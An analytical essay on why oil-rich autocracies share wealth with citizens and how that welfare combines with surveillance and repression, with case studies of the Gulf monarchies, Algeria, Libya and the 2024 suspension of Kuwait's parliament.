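Perhaps some rulers would like to share but lack the officials to do it. Slater and Fenner (2011), in *State Power and Staying Power*, argue that the state is an autocrat's strongest weapon because it lets him coerce rivals, raise revenue and register citizens. Oman, mountainous and thinly populated, had almost no administration in 1970, yet its government opened 65 schools in three years with the help of British advisers. Eibl and Hertog also found no general increase in state capacity after mass threats. An oil ruler can apparently hire much of the expertise he needs to run clinics, so a weak state is a poor explanation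 for twenty years of neglect.

Kinship explains even less. Said and Qaboos belonged to the same dynasty and practised the same religion, but treated their subjects in opposite ways. Obiang has shared power with his relatives, but so have the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar.

The ruler's beliefs are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Said and his son faced the same rebels but disagreed about whether schools would encourage them. Both wanted to keep the throne, and Said might have built schools if he had shared his son's view of what causes revolutions. A threat of revolt therefore explains sharing only if the ruler believes that benefits will reduce the threat, as Arab rulers of the 1960s increasingly did. In 1967 Sheikh Rashid of Dubai approvingly quoted King Faisal of Saudi Arabia as saying that revolution comes from poverty.

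### Giving in order to create dependence

In *Coercive Distribution*, Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018) argue that authoritarian regimes distribute wealth on their own initiative, to weaken rival elites and make ordinary people depend on the state. Land reform can do both when a government takes estates from landlords and gives peasants plots that they can't sell or mortgage. Mexico's ruling party distributed land on such terms for much of the twentieth century.

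The timing in Oman supports Eibl and Hertog's explanation. Said could have used his oil money to make Omanis dependent before the rebellion spread, but he did not. Qaboos began spending within days of a coup that the rebels had provoked.

Left-wing movements had virtually disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, yet the government continued to provide generous services. The better explanation is Albertus and colleagues' view that rulers want their people to depend on them, since a ruler with that motive has a reason to keep giving when nobody threatens him. The Gulf rulers' preference for state jobs and housing over cash also fits this motive. Eibl and Hertog argue instead that welfare is hard to withdraw, because cuts give opponents a cause to rally around. That can explain why a ruler doesn't cut benefits, but not why he would add to them.

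Equatorial Guinea is harder to explain by coercive distribution. Obiang had the money and seemingly as much use for dependants as any sultan. Perhaps he saw no need for them because few people could organise against him, or perhaps his government could not have registered people and reached them. Either way, wanting dependants can't be enough to make a ruler share. Most plausibly, fear starts the giving, and the ruler then finds other uses for it.

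### Qatar and Abu Dhabi

The rulers of Qatar and Abu Dhabi are among the most generous to their nationals, though they have faced nothing like the Dhofar rebellion in the past fifty years. Eibl and Hertog would reply that the danger came earlier. They report that after the Second World War, fear of nationalist and left-wing movements led rulers across the Arabian Peninsula to expand welfare.

In 1963, demonstrators in Qatar carried photographs of Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president whose Arab nationalism alarmed the region's monarchs. Qatar's ruler, Sheikh Ahmad, responded mainly with material promises, and his government expanded public services for the rest of the decade. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Shakhbut refused to spend his new oil wealth, and British diplomats predicted in 1964 that this would eventually lead to revolution. Two years later, tribal leaders threatened to mobilise against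 him. His brother Zayed, who privately feared communists, overthrew him with British support and immediately began a large development programme.

Neither case fits Eibl and Hertog's own definition well. The Qatari demonstrations were more like a passing protest than a permanent organisation, and the tribal leaders in Abu Dhabi were more like rivals within the elite. The rulers may have been more worried by what Egypt's allies had done to kings elsewhere, as in Iraq in 1958, than by what their own subjects had done.

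Fear from that period also can't explain why both governments kept increasing benefits for decades after Arab nationalism had faded. Their enormous rents probably can, because, as in the bargain model, a ruler with several times Oman's rent per national can be very generous and still be immensely wealthy. But some fear remained. In September 2011, after uprisings had overthrown the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, Qatar raised civil servants' basic pay by 60 per cent, although it had seen no uprising itself. So in the richest states, the threat better explains why sharing began than how generous it became.

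### Algeria and Libya

Algeria and Libya are a less clear-cut pair, because neither government simply plundered. Libya pumped about as much oil as Algeria in 2010 and had about a sixth of the population, though Algeria also exported a great deal of gas. Muammar Gaddafi, who had seized power in 1969, built housing, schools and hospitals while his family and allies enriched themselves. He was killed in 2011 while Algeria's government survived, although Libya's higher rent per head would suggest that he was the safer ruler. *Oil, Ideology and Regime Adaptation in the Rentier Republics*, an article in a student journal at Harvard, calls Libya the only major oil-producing state to fall.

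Elbadawi, in *Autocratic Heterogeneity and Democratic Transition*, contrasts Algeria and Libya and asks why some leaders, as in Algeria, share rents to curb revolutionary fervour while others do not. The threat explanation may account for the difference. Algeria's generals cancelled an election in 1992 that an Islamist party was about to win, then fought a civil war against armed Islamists, so they knew what a mass movement could do. Gaddafi had mostly dealt with coup plots and a much smaller Islamist insurgency in the east.

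The history doesn't match the theory closely, though. Algeria built most of its free schools and hospitals under the socialist governments that followed independence in 1962, long before the Islamists organised. The Islamists were also a religious movement, a kind for which Eibl and Hertog found no clear effect. Ideology explains the early years better. Algeria's rulers had come to power through a popular war against France, Gaddafi called his system socialist, and both had promised to share their countries' wealth.

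In 2011 the Algerian and Libyan governments both tried to buy support. Algeria increased social spending, promised minor political reforms and showed that it was willing to use force. In late February, Libyan state television announced 500 dinars (about $400) for every family and pay rises of up to 150 per cent for some state employees. By then the rebels held Benghazi, Libya's second-largest city, and in March foreign air forces began attacking Gaddafi's troops. Because of the foreign intervention, we can't tell whether earlier or larger payments would have saved him.

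Algeria's rulers shared wealth but kept control of its source. Dris (2022) argues that the country's political opening after 1989 stalled because the people who controlled the rent blocked the growth of a productive economy. That growth would have created an independent business class and a working class, which he considers necessary for democracy. Algeria's elite could therefore spend heavily on the public and still prevent it from earning its own income.

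Spending did not win Algeria's government much obedience either. In 2019 a mass movement known as the Hirak forced President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to resign. *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* (2024) describes an online experiment with 9,721 Algerians, conducted while the movement was still active. When participants learned how high the country's fuel subsidies were and how low its taxes were, they rated the government's performance more highly but were no less inclined to join the protests. The experiment only changed what people knew about their benefits, and a government that threatened to take the subsidies away might have got a different response.

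## How much surveillance and repression accompany the welfare?

Gulf rulers, including the richest, punish people severely for what they say, which suggests that benefits alone do not keep citizens quiet. In the United Arab Emirates, judges have handed down 67 life sentences in a case that goes back to calls for reform in 2010 and 2011. Only a small minority of people receive such sentences, however. The punishments show that some citizens reject the authoritarian bargain, but not how many others would if speaking were safe.

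### Saudi Arabia and Bahrain in 2011

By mid-February 2011, protesters had forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and Saudi activists were using Facebook and Twitter to plan a "day of rage" for 11 March. King Abdullah first responded with money. In late February he issued 19 orders worth 135 billion riyals ($36 billion), according to *Returning king announces massive handouts as protests engulf Arab world*, an article in the business magazine MEED. He made a 15 per cent rise in government salaries permanent, introduced a year's benefit for jobless Saudis and wrote off the loans of prisoners and the dead. MEED also reported that some Saudis thought handouts were no longer enough.

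Security forces prevented the protests planned for 11 March. Three days later Saudi troops entered Bahrain, and on 18 March the king announced a second package of about 350 billion riyals ($93 billion). The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits* (2011), a news agency report, lists the main items:

- 250 billion riyals for 500,000 homes
- two months' extra pay for civil servants and the military, and the same sum for university students
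- a minimum public wage of 3,000 riyals a month, up from 2,185
- 2,000 riyals a month for people looking for work

In the same speech the king created 60,000 military and security jobs, gave about a billion riyals to religious bodies, including the religious police, and banned criticism of the kingdom's senior cleric. He thanked the clergy for their religious rulings against demonstrations. The National's *Saudi king promises reforms, wage increases and anti-corruption panel* noted that the security jobs would both employ idle young men and help the kingdom stop protests.

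The total is uncertain. The chief economist of Banque Saudi Fransi put the two packages at 29.7 per cent of the kingdom's 2010 GDP, which implies about $129 billion. But MEED's *Saudi Arabia outlaws criticism of religious establishment* reported that the 350 billion riyals included the 135 billion from February. If so, the total was $93 billion, or about 21 per cent of GDP. Both figures are for promised spending, not a single year's spending, and over two thirds of the larger package was for homes not yet built.

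Other Gulf rulers did the same on a smaller scale. Qatar's pay rise cost $8 billion, and Abu Dhabi planned nearly $2 billion in housing loans. Knowledge at Wharton's *To Stave Off Arab Spring Revolts, Saudi Arabia and Fellow Gulf Countries* cites a bank's estimate of $150 billion for the region. That figure may include the same double count.

Bahrain had much less oil money per national, and its ruler relied more on force. King Hamad offered every Bahraini family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) days before the protests began, but thousands still occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital to demand elections and a constitutional monarchy. When his own police could not clear it, he asked his neighbours for help, and they sent 1,000 Saudi troops and 500 Emirati police (Clarke 2025, *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*). Bahraini forces then cleared the roundabout and demolished its monument.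 The Gulf states also set up a $20 billion aid fund for Bahrain and Oman.

The best account of what followed comes from an inquiry ordered by the king and led by the Egyptian-American lawyer Cherif Bassiouni. PBS's *Independent Commission* gives the death toll as 35. The inquiry found that security forces used excessive force and that their treatment of detainees amounted to torture in many cases. Human Rights Watch adds that employers and universities unfairly dismissed thousands of workers and students.

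The *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011) examines dismissals at ministries, the national airline and the aluminium company, and the suspension of scholarships. It also describes a television programme that showed photographs of protesters and called them traitors. The programme named an athlete on 4 April, and the authorities arrested him the next day. A newspaper forced out one journalist, who later heard that a member of parliament had complained about her Facebook page.

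The two monarchies survived, but their experience doesn't show that benefits prevent revolt. The Saudi government used money, police and religious rulings within a few weeks, so nobody can say which mattered most. The order of events suggests that the king did not trust money alone, since he promised the most after his police had stopped the main protest. Small protests continued in the east, where most Saudi Shia live, and on the day of the king's speech security forces fired tear gas at demonstrators in the city of Qatif. In Bahrain, force suppressed the protests after money had failed to stop them.

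### Prison for social media posts

Saudi courts have since given people long sentences for what they write online, often under vague laws against terrorism and cybercrime. The cases in the table come from Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia*, a review of events in 2025; *Abdulrahman al-Sadhan*, a prisoner profile by the Saudi human rights group ALQST; The Express Tribune's *‘Posts’ land Saudi teacher in jail* (2024); Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025*; and CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms.

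| | Reason for the case | Sentence | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abdulrahman al-Sadhan**, aid worker | Satirical posts on X | 20 years, then a 20-year travel ban (2021) | In prison |
| **Asaad al-Ghamdi**, teacher | Critical posts | 20 years (2024) | Free since early 2025, under restrictions |
| **Mohammed al-Bejadi**, co-founder of a banned rights association | Human rights activism | 10 years, half of it suspended (2018), then 25 years (2025) | In prison |
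| **Ahmed al-Doush**, British visitor | Posts and an alleged link to an exiled critic; the family never saw the charges | 10 years, cut to 8 on appeal (2025) | In prison |
| **Turki al-Jasser**, journalist known for exposing royal corruption | National security charges, in a secret trial | Death | Executed in June 2025 |

Saudi Arabia released at least 44 such prisoners between December 2024 and February 2025. They included Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student whom an appeal court once sentenced to 34 years in prison for her tweets. Those released still face travel bans and surveillance. Others remain in prison, including Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor who supported women's rights online and posted photographs of herself without an abaya, the traditional robe.

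Some of these cases concern the oil money. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia Hosting UN Internet Conference Amid Crackdown* (2024) reports that in 2017 Saudi authorities arrested the economist Essam al-Zamel, who had disputed government claims about the planned sale of shares in Aramco. Citizens can't judge whether their share of the oil money is fair if asking how much there is can lead to prison.

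Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, gave Saudi Arabia 9 points out of 100 in its 2026 report, including 1 out of 40 for political rights. According to *Freedom House*, a summary by the rights group SANAD, the organisation named surveillance, the criminalisation of dissent and oil-funded public spending together as means of political control.

### The Emirati mass trials

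In March 2011, 133 of about a million Emiratis signed a petition asking their rulers for democratic reforms. Although the movement was small, the government charged 94 people with founding and running an organisation that aimed to overthrow it. In July 2013 a court convicted 69 people, eight in their absence, and sentenced them to seven to 15 years in prison, according to MENA Rights Group's *The “UAE84” case* (2026).

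When the sentences ended, the state kept most of the prisoners in detention and tried them again. The new case was against six organisations and 78 people, most of them defendants from the first trial. Prosecutors accused 43 men of establishing a secret organisation to commit violence and terrorism, and others of supporting it. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) traces the charges to peaceful activism, particularly the founding of an advocacy group in 2010.

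| Sentence | July 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 43 | 67 |
| 15 years | 5 | 5 |
| 10 years | 5 | 5 |
| Case dismissed | 24 | 0 |
| Acquitted | 1 | 1 |

Judging by the numbers, all 24 people whose cases the first court dismissed ended up with life sentences. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* confirms that a court convicted defendants after the earlier dismissal. The United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention concluded in 2013 that the detention of 61 people from the first trial was arbitrary. In 2023 it reached the same conclusion about 12 whom the state was still holding after their sentences had ended, but neither opinion led to the prisoners' release.

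The best-known defendant is Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer and poet who reported on abuses in the Emirates and elsewhere. In August 2016 he received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He was suspicious and sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, instead of opening the link. Citizen Lab found that the link would have installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which could listen to him through his iPhone and read his messages. The attempt shows how much effort somebody was willing to put into spying on one critic.

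Police arrested him in March 2017. In May 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for insulting the "status and prestige" of the state and harming relations with its neighbours through false reports, according to The New Arab's *Jailed UAE poet spotlighted in PEN imprisoned writers campaign*. He received another 15 years in the second mass trial. According to the latest reports, he remains in isolation at al-Sadr prison, allegedly without a bed.

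Surveillance has grown beyond individual targets. IFEX's *United Arab Emirates* relays another rights group's warning about facial-recognition networks and spyware there. Mass surveillance may mean a government needs fewer trials, because people who think the state can see their messages censor themselves. A low number of political prisoners is therefore poor evidence that few people have complaints.

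### Arrests during the war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 brought far more arrests. Amnesty International counted more than 1,000 across the six Gulf monarchies, mostly for sharing footage of Iranian attacks or opinions about the war. Infobae's *Amnistía denuncia la represión de los países del Golfo* (2026) reports at least 375 arrests in the Emirates, 313 in Qatar and more than 303 in Bahrain. RTP's *Amnistia Internacional denuncia repressão dos países do Golfo contra liberdade de expressão* reports that Saudi Arabia arrested only three foreigners for such posts, but asked Meta in April to restrict 144 accounts and pages.

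These arrests are weaker evidence about the bargain than the earlier trials. A government at war has a legitimate reason to stop people filming where missiles land, and many of those arrested were foreigners, who were never part of the bargain. Foreign workers in four Gulf states told Human Rights Watch and Amnesty that police checked phones at random. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026) quotes a restaurant worker in Kuwait who earned 150 dinars a month and had heard of fines of 1,000 dinars, nearly seven months' pay.

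In Bahrain, prosecutors sought the death penalty in some cases against citizens who marched against the American and Israeli attacks or mourned Iran's supreme leader, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bahrain* (2026). The government also moved to take nationality from 69 people, and Kuwait took it from more than 1,200 in one decree without giving reasons. A Gulf national who loses citizenship also loses the claim to a house, a state job and subsidies.

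### Can surveys show that citizens are content?

Nimah Mazaheri's *Hydrocarbon Citizens* (2024) is the most thorough study of what people in the oil states think. It uses the first five rounds of the Arab Barometer opinion polls, the last of which ended in 2018–19, and two 2018 surveys in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The Arab Barometer has polled Saudi Arabia only once, in 2011, and has never polled the Emirates, so evidence on the two most powerful Gulf monarchies is thin.

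Mazaheri argues that citizens of oil states share political attitudes that set them apart from other Arabs, including greater faith in the government. He gives three reasons. Oil income is unpredictable, so people look to the state to manage it. Individuals can't easily profit from oil on their own. And Western companies' past exploitation of the region's oil led people to want a strong, paternal government.

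Giacomo Luciani, who developed the idea of the allocation state, reviewed the book in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. He accepts that people in the Gulf are politically quiet but finds little in the surveys to support the three reasons. Resentment of foreign companies mattered in Iran, Iraq and Kuwait, he writes, but not in Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the Emirates. He also doubts that respondents felt safe enough to speak their minds, given the surveillance and harsh punishment of even mild dissent.

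The effect of such fear on a survey could be large. If supporters always answer honestly and some critics pretend to be supporters, then

reported support = true support + (1 − true support) × share of critics who pretend

Suppose 85 per cent of respondents tell an interviewer that they support the government:

| Share of critics who pretend | True support |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Half | 70% |
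| Four in five | 25% |

Respondents could give the same answer under a popular ruler or an unpopular one, so the survey can't show which row applies. Critics may also refuse to take part, which would raise the reported figure further.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I support the government", and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.3, about 70 per cent support the government, though no respondent has said so directly. The method needs large samples, and a respondent who agrees with none of the four statements still reveals that he doesn't support the government.

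Mazaheri has a partial defence, because he compares oil states with others. If Egyptians are as frightened as Saudis, fear inflates both sets of answers and the difference between them may still be real. But Tunisians could criticise their government fairly freely for most of the decade after 2011, so comparing oil states with Tunisia would mix the effect of oil with the effect of fear.

Public gratitude is just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 an Emirati court sentenced the Egyptian poet Abdul Rahman al-Qaradawi to ten years for activities it considered a threat to public security. The president pardoned him within days. Khaleej Times' *'This is my testimony'* (2026) reports that al-Qaradawi then thanked the president and said nobody had mistreated him. He may have meant it, but he would have had good reason to write the same thing if he had not.

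Many Gulf citizens probably support their rulers despite the repression, especially when they compare their own lives with those of people in Iraq, Syria or Yemen. The surveys suggest that open demand for democracy is low, but they can't show how much of that comes from benefits, fear, state propaganda or the failure of nearby revolutions.

### Gulf money against uprisings abroad

Gulf states helped defeat those revolutions. Clarke argues that since 2011 oil wealth has protected autocracy more by funding the defeat of democratic movements abroad than by buying off citizens at home. Rich oil states funded autocrats and their parties, armed groups that fought against democratic change, and occasionally sent their own forces.

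He examines ten uprisings, six in 2011 and four in 2019. Oil-rich governments intervened against democracy in nine of them, all but Algeria. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates led the intervention in six of the nine, and Iran led it in Syria, Iraq and Lebanon. Three of the nine regimes survived, two countries returned to autocracy after a democratic opening, and four fell into civil war.

Egypt is the clearest case of money following a coup. In July 2013 General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, after protests whose organisers had received Emirati funds. Within about a week Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kuwait publicly announced $12 billion in aid. One of Morsi's aides told Clarke that Emirati officials had earlier warned a colleague that "the success of a democratic model in Egypt directly threatens our government", though this quotation is second-hand and comes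 from Morsi's side.

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates announced $3 billion for the generals who took over Sudan in 2019. In Libya, Saudi Arabia gave the commander Khalifa Haftar tens of millions of dollars for an attack on the capital, and the Emirates bombed his opponents. The two states launched a war in Yemen in 2015 that has contributed to an estimated 377,000 deaths.

Clarke thinks the money was probably decisive in defeating Bahrain's movement but marginal in Tunisia, and he accepts that generals, businessmen and political mistakes inside each country mattered too. He has almost nothing to compare the nine cases with, which is a more serious problem for his argument. Algeria, the only uprising without such intervention, did not produce a democracy either. Oil states may also have chosen to help autocrats who already had a good chance of winning.

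Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also had mixed motives. They feared Iran, the Muslim Brotherhood (an Islamist movement with branches in both countries), and the example of a successful democracy. Luciani agrees that the Gulf governments undermined democratic transitions, but he regards Qatar as an exception because it backed the Islamist parties that did well in elections. So oil money lets a ruler intervene, but it doesn't determine which side he takes.

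If Clarke is even partly right, studies that compare oil states with their neighbours may underestimate the effect of oil. Egypt has little oil income per person, so a researcher would class it as a country with little oil, even though Gulf oil money helped to pay for its return to autocracy.

### Do welfare and repression replace each other?

In the bargain model, a ruler who makes revolt riskier can pay his citizens less, so repression substitutes for welfare. In 2011 the Saudi king increased both. This could still fit the model, because the danger of revolt had also grown.

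In the earlier example, the ruler must provide 20 because people would gain 30 from revolt and lose 10. If unrest abroad makes success seem more likely and raises the gain to 50, he must provide 40. If he then hires police and raises the loss to 20, he needs to provide only 30. Welfare and repression have both increased, yet each added unit of repression still reduces the welfare he must provide by one unit.

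The model leaves out several ways that welfare and repression strengthen each other. Benefits give the state something to take away, and Bahrain's dismissed workers and suspended students lost theirs. State pay also gives the police a stake in the regime, but a controller whose AI did the watching and policing would not have that reason to share. Censorship, in turn, hides how much money there is and who gets it, which makes it easier to satisfy people with less.

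Gray, in *Political Economy Dynamics in the Arab Gulf States*, likewise attributes the monarchies' survival to their ability to co-opt, repress and regulate, and he thinks unrest remains a threat to them. Benefits and repression together explain the evidence better than either does alone. Benefits probably help to explain why so few nationals join the opposition, and repression probably helps to explain why those few can't recruit others.

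Repression in the Emirates, however, is hard to explain as a way for rulers to save money on welfare. They imposed their harshest sentences more than a decade after the petition, when there was no visible mass movement and plenty of money to keep nationals comfortable. Generous benefits did not make them more tolerant, perhaps because they overestimate the danger, or perhaps because repression has so few drawbacks for them that they see no reason to use less of it.

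Nobody can observe how Emiratis or Saudis would behave if they kept the benefits and could speak freely. The closest example in the Gulf is Kuwait, where for decades nationals had both generous benefits and an elected parliament whose members could question ministers.

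## What happened to Kuwait's elected parliament?

From 1963 to 2024, apart from two long interruptions, Kuwaitis elected a National Assembly that could reject laws and force ministers out of office. No other Gulf ruling family has given its citizens as much say in government. In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended the articles of the constitution that protected it. By late 2026 he had not restored it. Kuwait's history helps explain why an oil-rich ruler might grant political rights and how easily he can take them away.

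### Why the ruling family gave way

Before oil, Kuwait's rulers got most of their income from duties on merchants' trade, and the merchants expected a say in government in return. Kuwaitis elected a consultative council in 1921, but personal rivalries soon ended it. In 1938 leading merchants backed a more ambitious legislative council, which tried to control government decisions, but the ruler shut it down by force within months. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* treats these councils as forerunners of the modern parliament. Abdullah al-Salim, a member of the ruling family, chaired the 1938 council and later, as emir, helped to shape the constitution.

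He was also the emir who bought land from prominent families at inflated prices in the 1950s, so he knew how to share wealth without sharing power. Yet after Kuwait became independent from Britain in June 1961, he let voters elect an assembly to write a constitution. He approved it in November 1962, and Kuwaitis elected their first National Assembly two months later.

Reformers had pressed him to do it. New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait's Parliament* gives much of the credit to Ahmad al-Khatib, one of Kuwait's first doctors. He became an Arab nationalist as a student in Beirut, campaigned for an elected assembly after returning home, and served in the body that drafted the constitution.

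The emir also faced a threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait as its own territory within a week of independence. Britain sent troops to protect Kuwait. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb argues that this threat did much to persuade the emir to allow an elected assembly. He needed other governments to accept Kuwait as a genuine country and Kuwaitis to be loyal to it, and an assembly helped with both. Winning over the merchants by buying land couldn't convince the outside world that Kuwaitis wanted to live under the Al Sabah.

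### What the assembly could and could not do

The assembly had 50 elected members, and the ministers sat and voted with them. Every law needed its approval. According to Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose* (2024), the assembly could override the emir's veto by a simple majority and withdraw confidence from a minister. Members could first question the minister formally (interpellation). The emir's choice of crown prince also needed a majority in the assembly. In 2006 the assembly removed an emir, Saad al-Abdullah, who was too ill to rule.

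But the emir appointed the prime minister, who always came from the ruling family. Members could bring down a government but could not form one, so they had good reason to attack ministers and little reason to defend unpopular decisions, even necessary ones.

### The suspensions of 1976 and 1986

Emirs have closed the assembly in breach of the constitution three times:

| | Circumstances | Return of the assembly |
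|---|---|---|
| **1976** | Two sheikhs were competing to become crown prince, and the government complained of conflict with the assembly | 1981, after a campaign by newspapers and associations |
| **1986** | The assembly was investigating a stock market crash | 1992, after the Iraqi occupation |
| **2024** | The succession was again open, and members opposed the emir's choice of interior minister | None by late 2026 |

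In 1986 the emir dissolved the assembly before members could use embarrassing central bank records on a stock market crash. Investors had traded shares in companies without any assets on an unofficial exchange, the Souq al-Manakh, until it crashed in 1982. The assembly elected in 1985 forced the justice minister, a member of the ruling family, to resign within a month, and the Constitutional Court then gave it access to the records. According to the Arab Reform Initiative paper, which defends the 2024 suspension, the assemblies of both 1976 and 1986 had repeatedly sought accurate information about Kuwait's finances, particularly oil.

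In 1989, Kuwaitis began to campaign for the assembly's return at Monday gatherings in *diwaniyas*, the rooms where families receive guests. The emir was still resisting when Iraq invaded in August 1990. The ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia, where it had to persuade foreign governments that it represented Kuwaitis and deserved help. At a conference in Jeddah that October, opposition leaders agreed to support the family in exchange for a commitment to restore the constitution. After the war, the United States also pressed the emir to restore the assembly, and Kuwaitis elected a new one in October 1992.

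Herb has to infer the emir's motives in 1961, but the exchange in 1990 was explicit. Although the Al Sabah still had Kuwait's foreign investments to spend in exile, money could not give them the legitimacy they needed, so they promised Kuwaitis a say in government.

### How the deadlock developed

The settlement held fairly well until 2006. Over the next 18 years Kuwait had ten elections, and only the assembly of 2016–20 served a full term. Members put hostile questions to ministers, cabinets resigned, and emirs dissolved one assembly after another. The conflict held up a law to let the government borrow and projects such as a new refinery at Al Zour.

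The rulers were partly to blame. In 2012 Emir Sabah al-Ahmad cut the number of candidates each voter could support from four to one. This broke up the opposition's blocs, as he had intended, but it also left him with dozens of independents to deal with one by one. According to New Lines Magazine, members submitted more than three times as many interpellations between 2012 and 2020 as between 2006 and 2012, so the yearly rate more than doubled. The government tried to win members over with favours such as senior posts in state agencies and medical treatment abroad.

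In June 2022 Mishal, then crown prince and speaking for his ailing brother, lawfully dissolved the assembly and called an election. He promised on television not to amend or suspend the constitution. He became emir in December 2023. Voters re-elected most of the previous members in April 2024, and about 30 of them publicly opposed the return of Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah as interior minister. Two members repeated the objection at a press conference on 6 May, and four days later Mishal closed the assembly.

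### The decree of 10 May 2024

Mishal transferred the assembly's powers to himself and the cabinet for up to four years, a period that ends in May 2028. He suspended all or part of seven articles, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait* lists:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| **51** | The emir and the assembly share the power to make laws |
| **56**, paragraphs 2 and 3 | Ministers may come from inside or outside the assembly, and may not number more than a third of its members |
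| **71**, paragraph 2 | The assembly reviews decrees that the emir issued in its absence |
| **79** | No law takes effect without the assembly's approval |
| **107** | An election follows within two months of a dissolution |
| **174** | Constitutional amendments need the assembly's consent |
| **181** | Nobody may suspend the constitution except under martial law |

Brown (2024) points out in *Kuwait in Suspended Animation* that the emir had to suspend the article that forbade him to suspend the others. Kuwaitis had a formal right to a political voice, but it depended on someone being able to make the emir respect it, and in 2024 no one could. The courts have not overruled him since. In June 2026 a panel of the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the law suspending the assembly's internal rules, as Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026)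 reports.

The emir also ordered a committee of experts to propose constitutional amendments within six months. After the cabinet and the emir considered them, either a referendum or a new assembly would decide. Brown, a political scientist who has followed Kuwait for decades, notes that the order repeats one from 1976 almost word for word. He distrusts both routes because voters in a referendum can only accept or reject what an appointed committee has written, and because it was unclear how anyone could elect a new assembly with the electoral provisions suspended.

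### Did the deadlock justify it?

The emir's defenders have a serious case for closing the assembly. The IMF reported in 2023 that the conflict between government and parliament had impeded important reforms. A Kuwaiti economist told the Arab Reform Initiative that members refused any plan that would upset their voters, citing the delayed privatisation of Kuwait Airways. Members also kept demanding more money for citizens. In January 2023 the assembly pushed for a law that would make the state buy citizens' personal loans and write off the interest, and the government stayed away from the session. Few Kuwaitis protested when the emir closed the assembly, which the paper attributes to relief.

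The defenders also mention corruption, but much of it happened in ministries run by the emir's appointees. The paper's examples include a scandal over about 240 million dinars ($800 million) of military funds under a former defence minister. Assembly members were not innocent either. Faisal al-Muslim, a member himself, alleged that a prime minister had been paying some other members. The allegation became public because a member could question the prime minister about it.

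Deadlock does not fully explain the emir's anger, because the government and the assembly elected in 2023 had been getting on better than their predecessors. In his first speech as emir, Mishal accused both of cooperating to harm the country through appointments and pardons. In 2024 he objected to members interfering in his choice of ministers and crown prince. Three weeks after closing the assembly, he named a crown prince, Sabah al-Khalid, without needing its vote. Deadlock may have made the suspension acceptable to many Kuwaitis, but Mishal also had a more personal reason for wanting the assembly closed.

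Even if deadlock was the main problem, closing the assembly was not the only solution. Demonstrators between 2012 and 2014 demanded ministers from outside the ruling family. An assembly that chose the government would have had to take responsibility for the government's decisions, including unpopular ones. This might not have worked any better, because the assembly was badly divided by then, but no emir tried it.

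Brown worries most that a long suspension will let the ruling family's property become mixed with public money, as he thinks it has in neighbouring states. There is no public proof that this has happened in Kuwait since 2024, but Kuwaitis would now find it harder to discover. Supporters of the assembly also had a setback abroad when Qatar gave up elections in favour of an appointed assembly, six months after Kuwait's suspension (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

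The authorities have also prosecuted the people most likely to object. In September 2026 Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced several former members of parliament to between one and three years in prison, mostly for social media posts, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). Some had criticised compulsory fingerprinting, and others had allegedly challenged the emir's powers. Those sentenced include Musallam al-Barrak, the opposition's best-known leader, who is abroad. The court also overturned 15 acquittals, including 12 of former members, and convicted the defendants without passing sentence. Days later another court upheld an eight-year sentence against former member Mohammed al-Mutairi.

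### What voice won Kuwaitis, and what it cost them

Herb's book compares Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates, which has comparable oil wealth but has never had a parliament with real power. The Emirates built large businesses in trade, tourism, aviation and property, while Kuwait continued to depend mainly on oil. Herb attributes much of the difference to Kuwait's assembly.

His argument starts from the Gulf's divided workforce. A new private company hires foreigners and passes its profits to its owners, so Kuwaitis who have state jobs and pay hardly any tax gain little from it. Higher state salaries benefit nearly every Kuwaiti family, so voters will elect members who spend the oil money on them instead of on new industries. In the Emirates, the ruling families and big merchants owned the land and companies that profited from growth, and no elected body could stop them from bringing in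 millions of foreigners to build Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

On this account, Kuwaitis used their political influence to get a government that put nationals first, most visibly in state pay. Nationals are about a third of Kuwait's residents, compared with roughly a tenth in the Emirates. For decades, Kuwaitis could also criticise ministers in ways that led to long prison terms for Emiratis. The downside was an economy more dependent on oil, and weaker public services, than in neighbouring states.

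How much of this the assembly caused is debatable. Dubai never had much oil and needed other sources of income whatever its politics, so the Emirates might have diversified even with a parliament. Emiratis also receive generous benefits without having a say in government, so the assembly can explain why Kuwait spends so much on state salaries, but not why Gulf nationals receive benefits at all. And if Kuwaitis preferred secure state jobs to a larger private economy, the lack of diversification was partly their choice. Their grandchildren and the foreign workers will share the consequences, though neither group had a vote.

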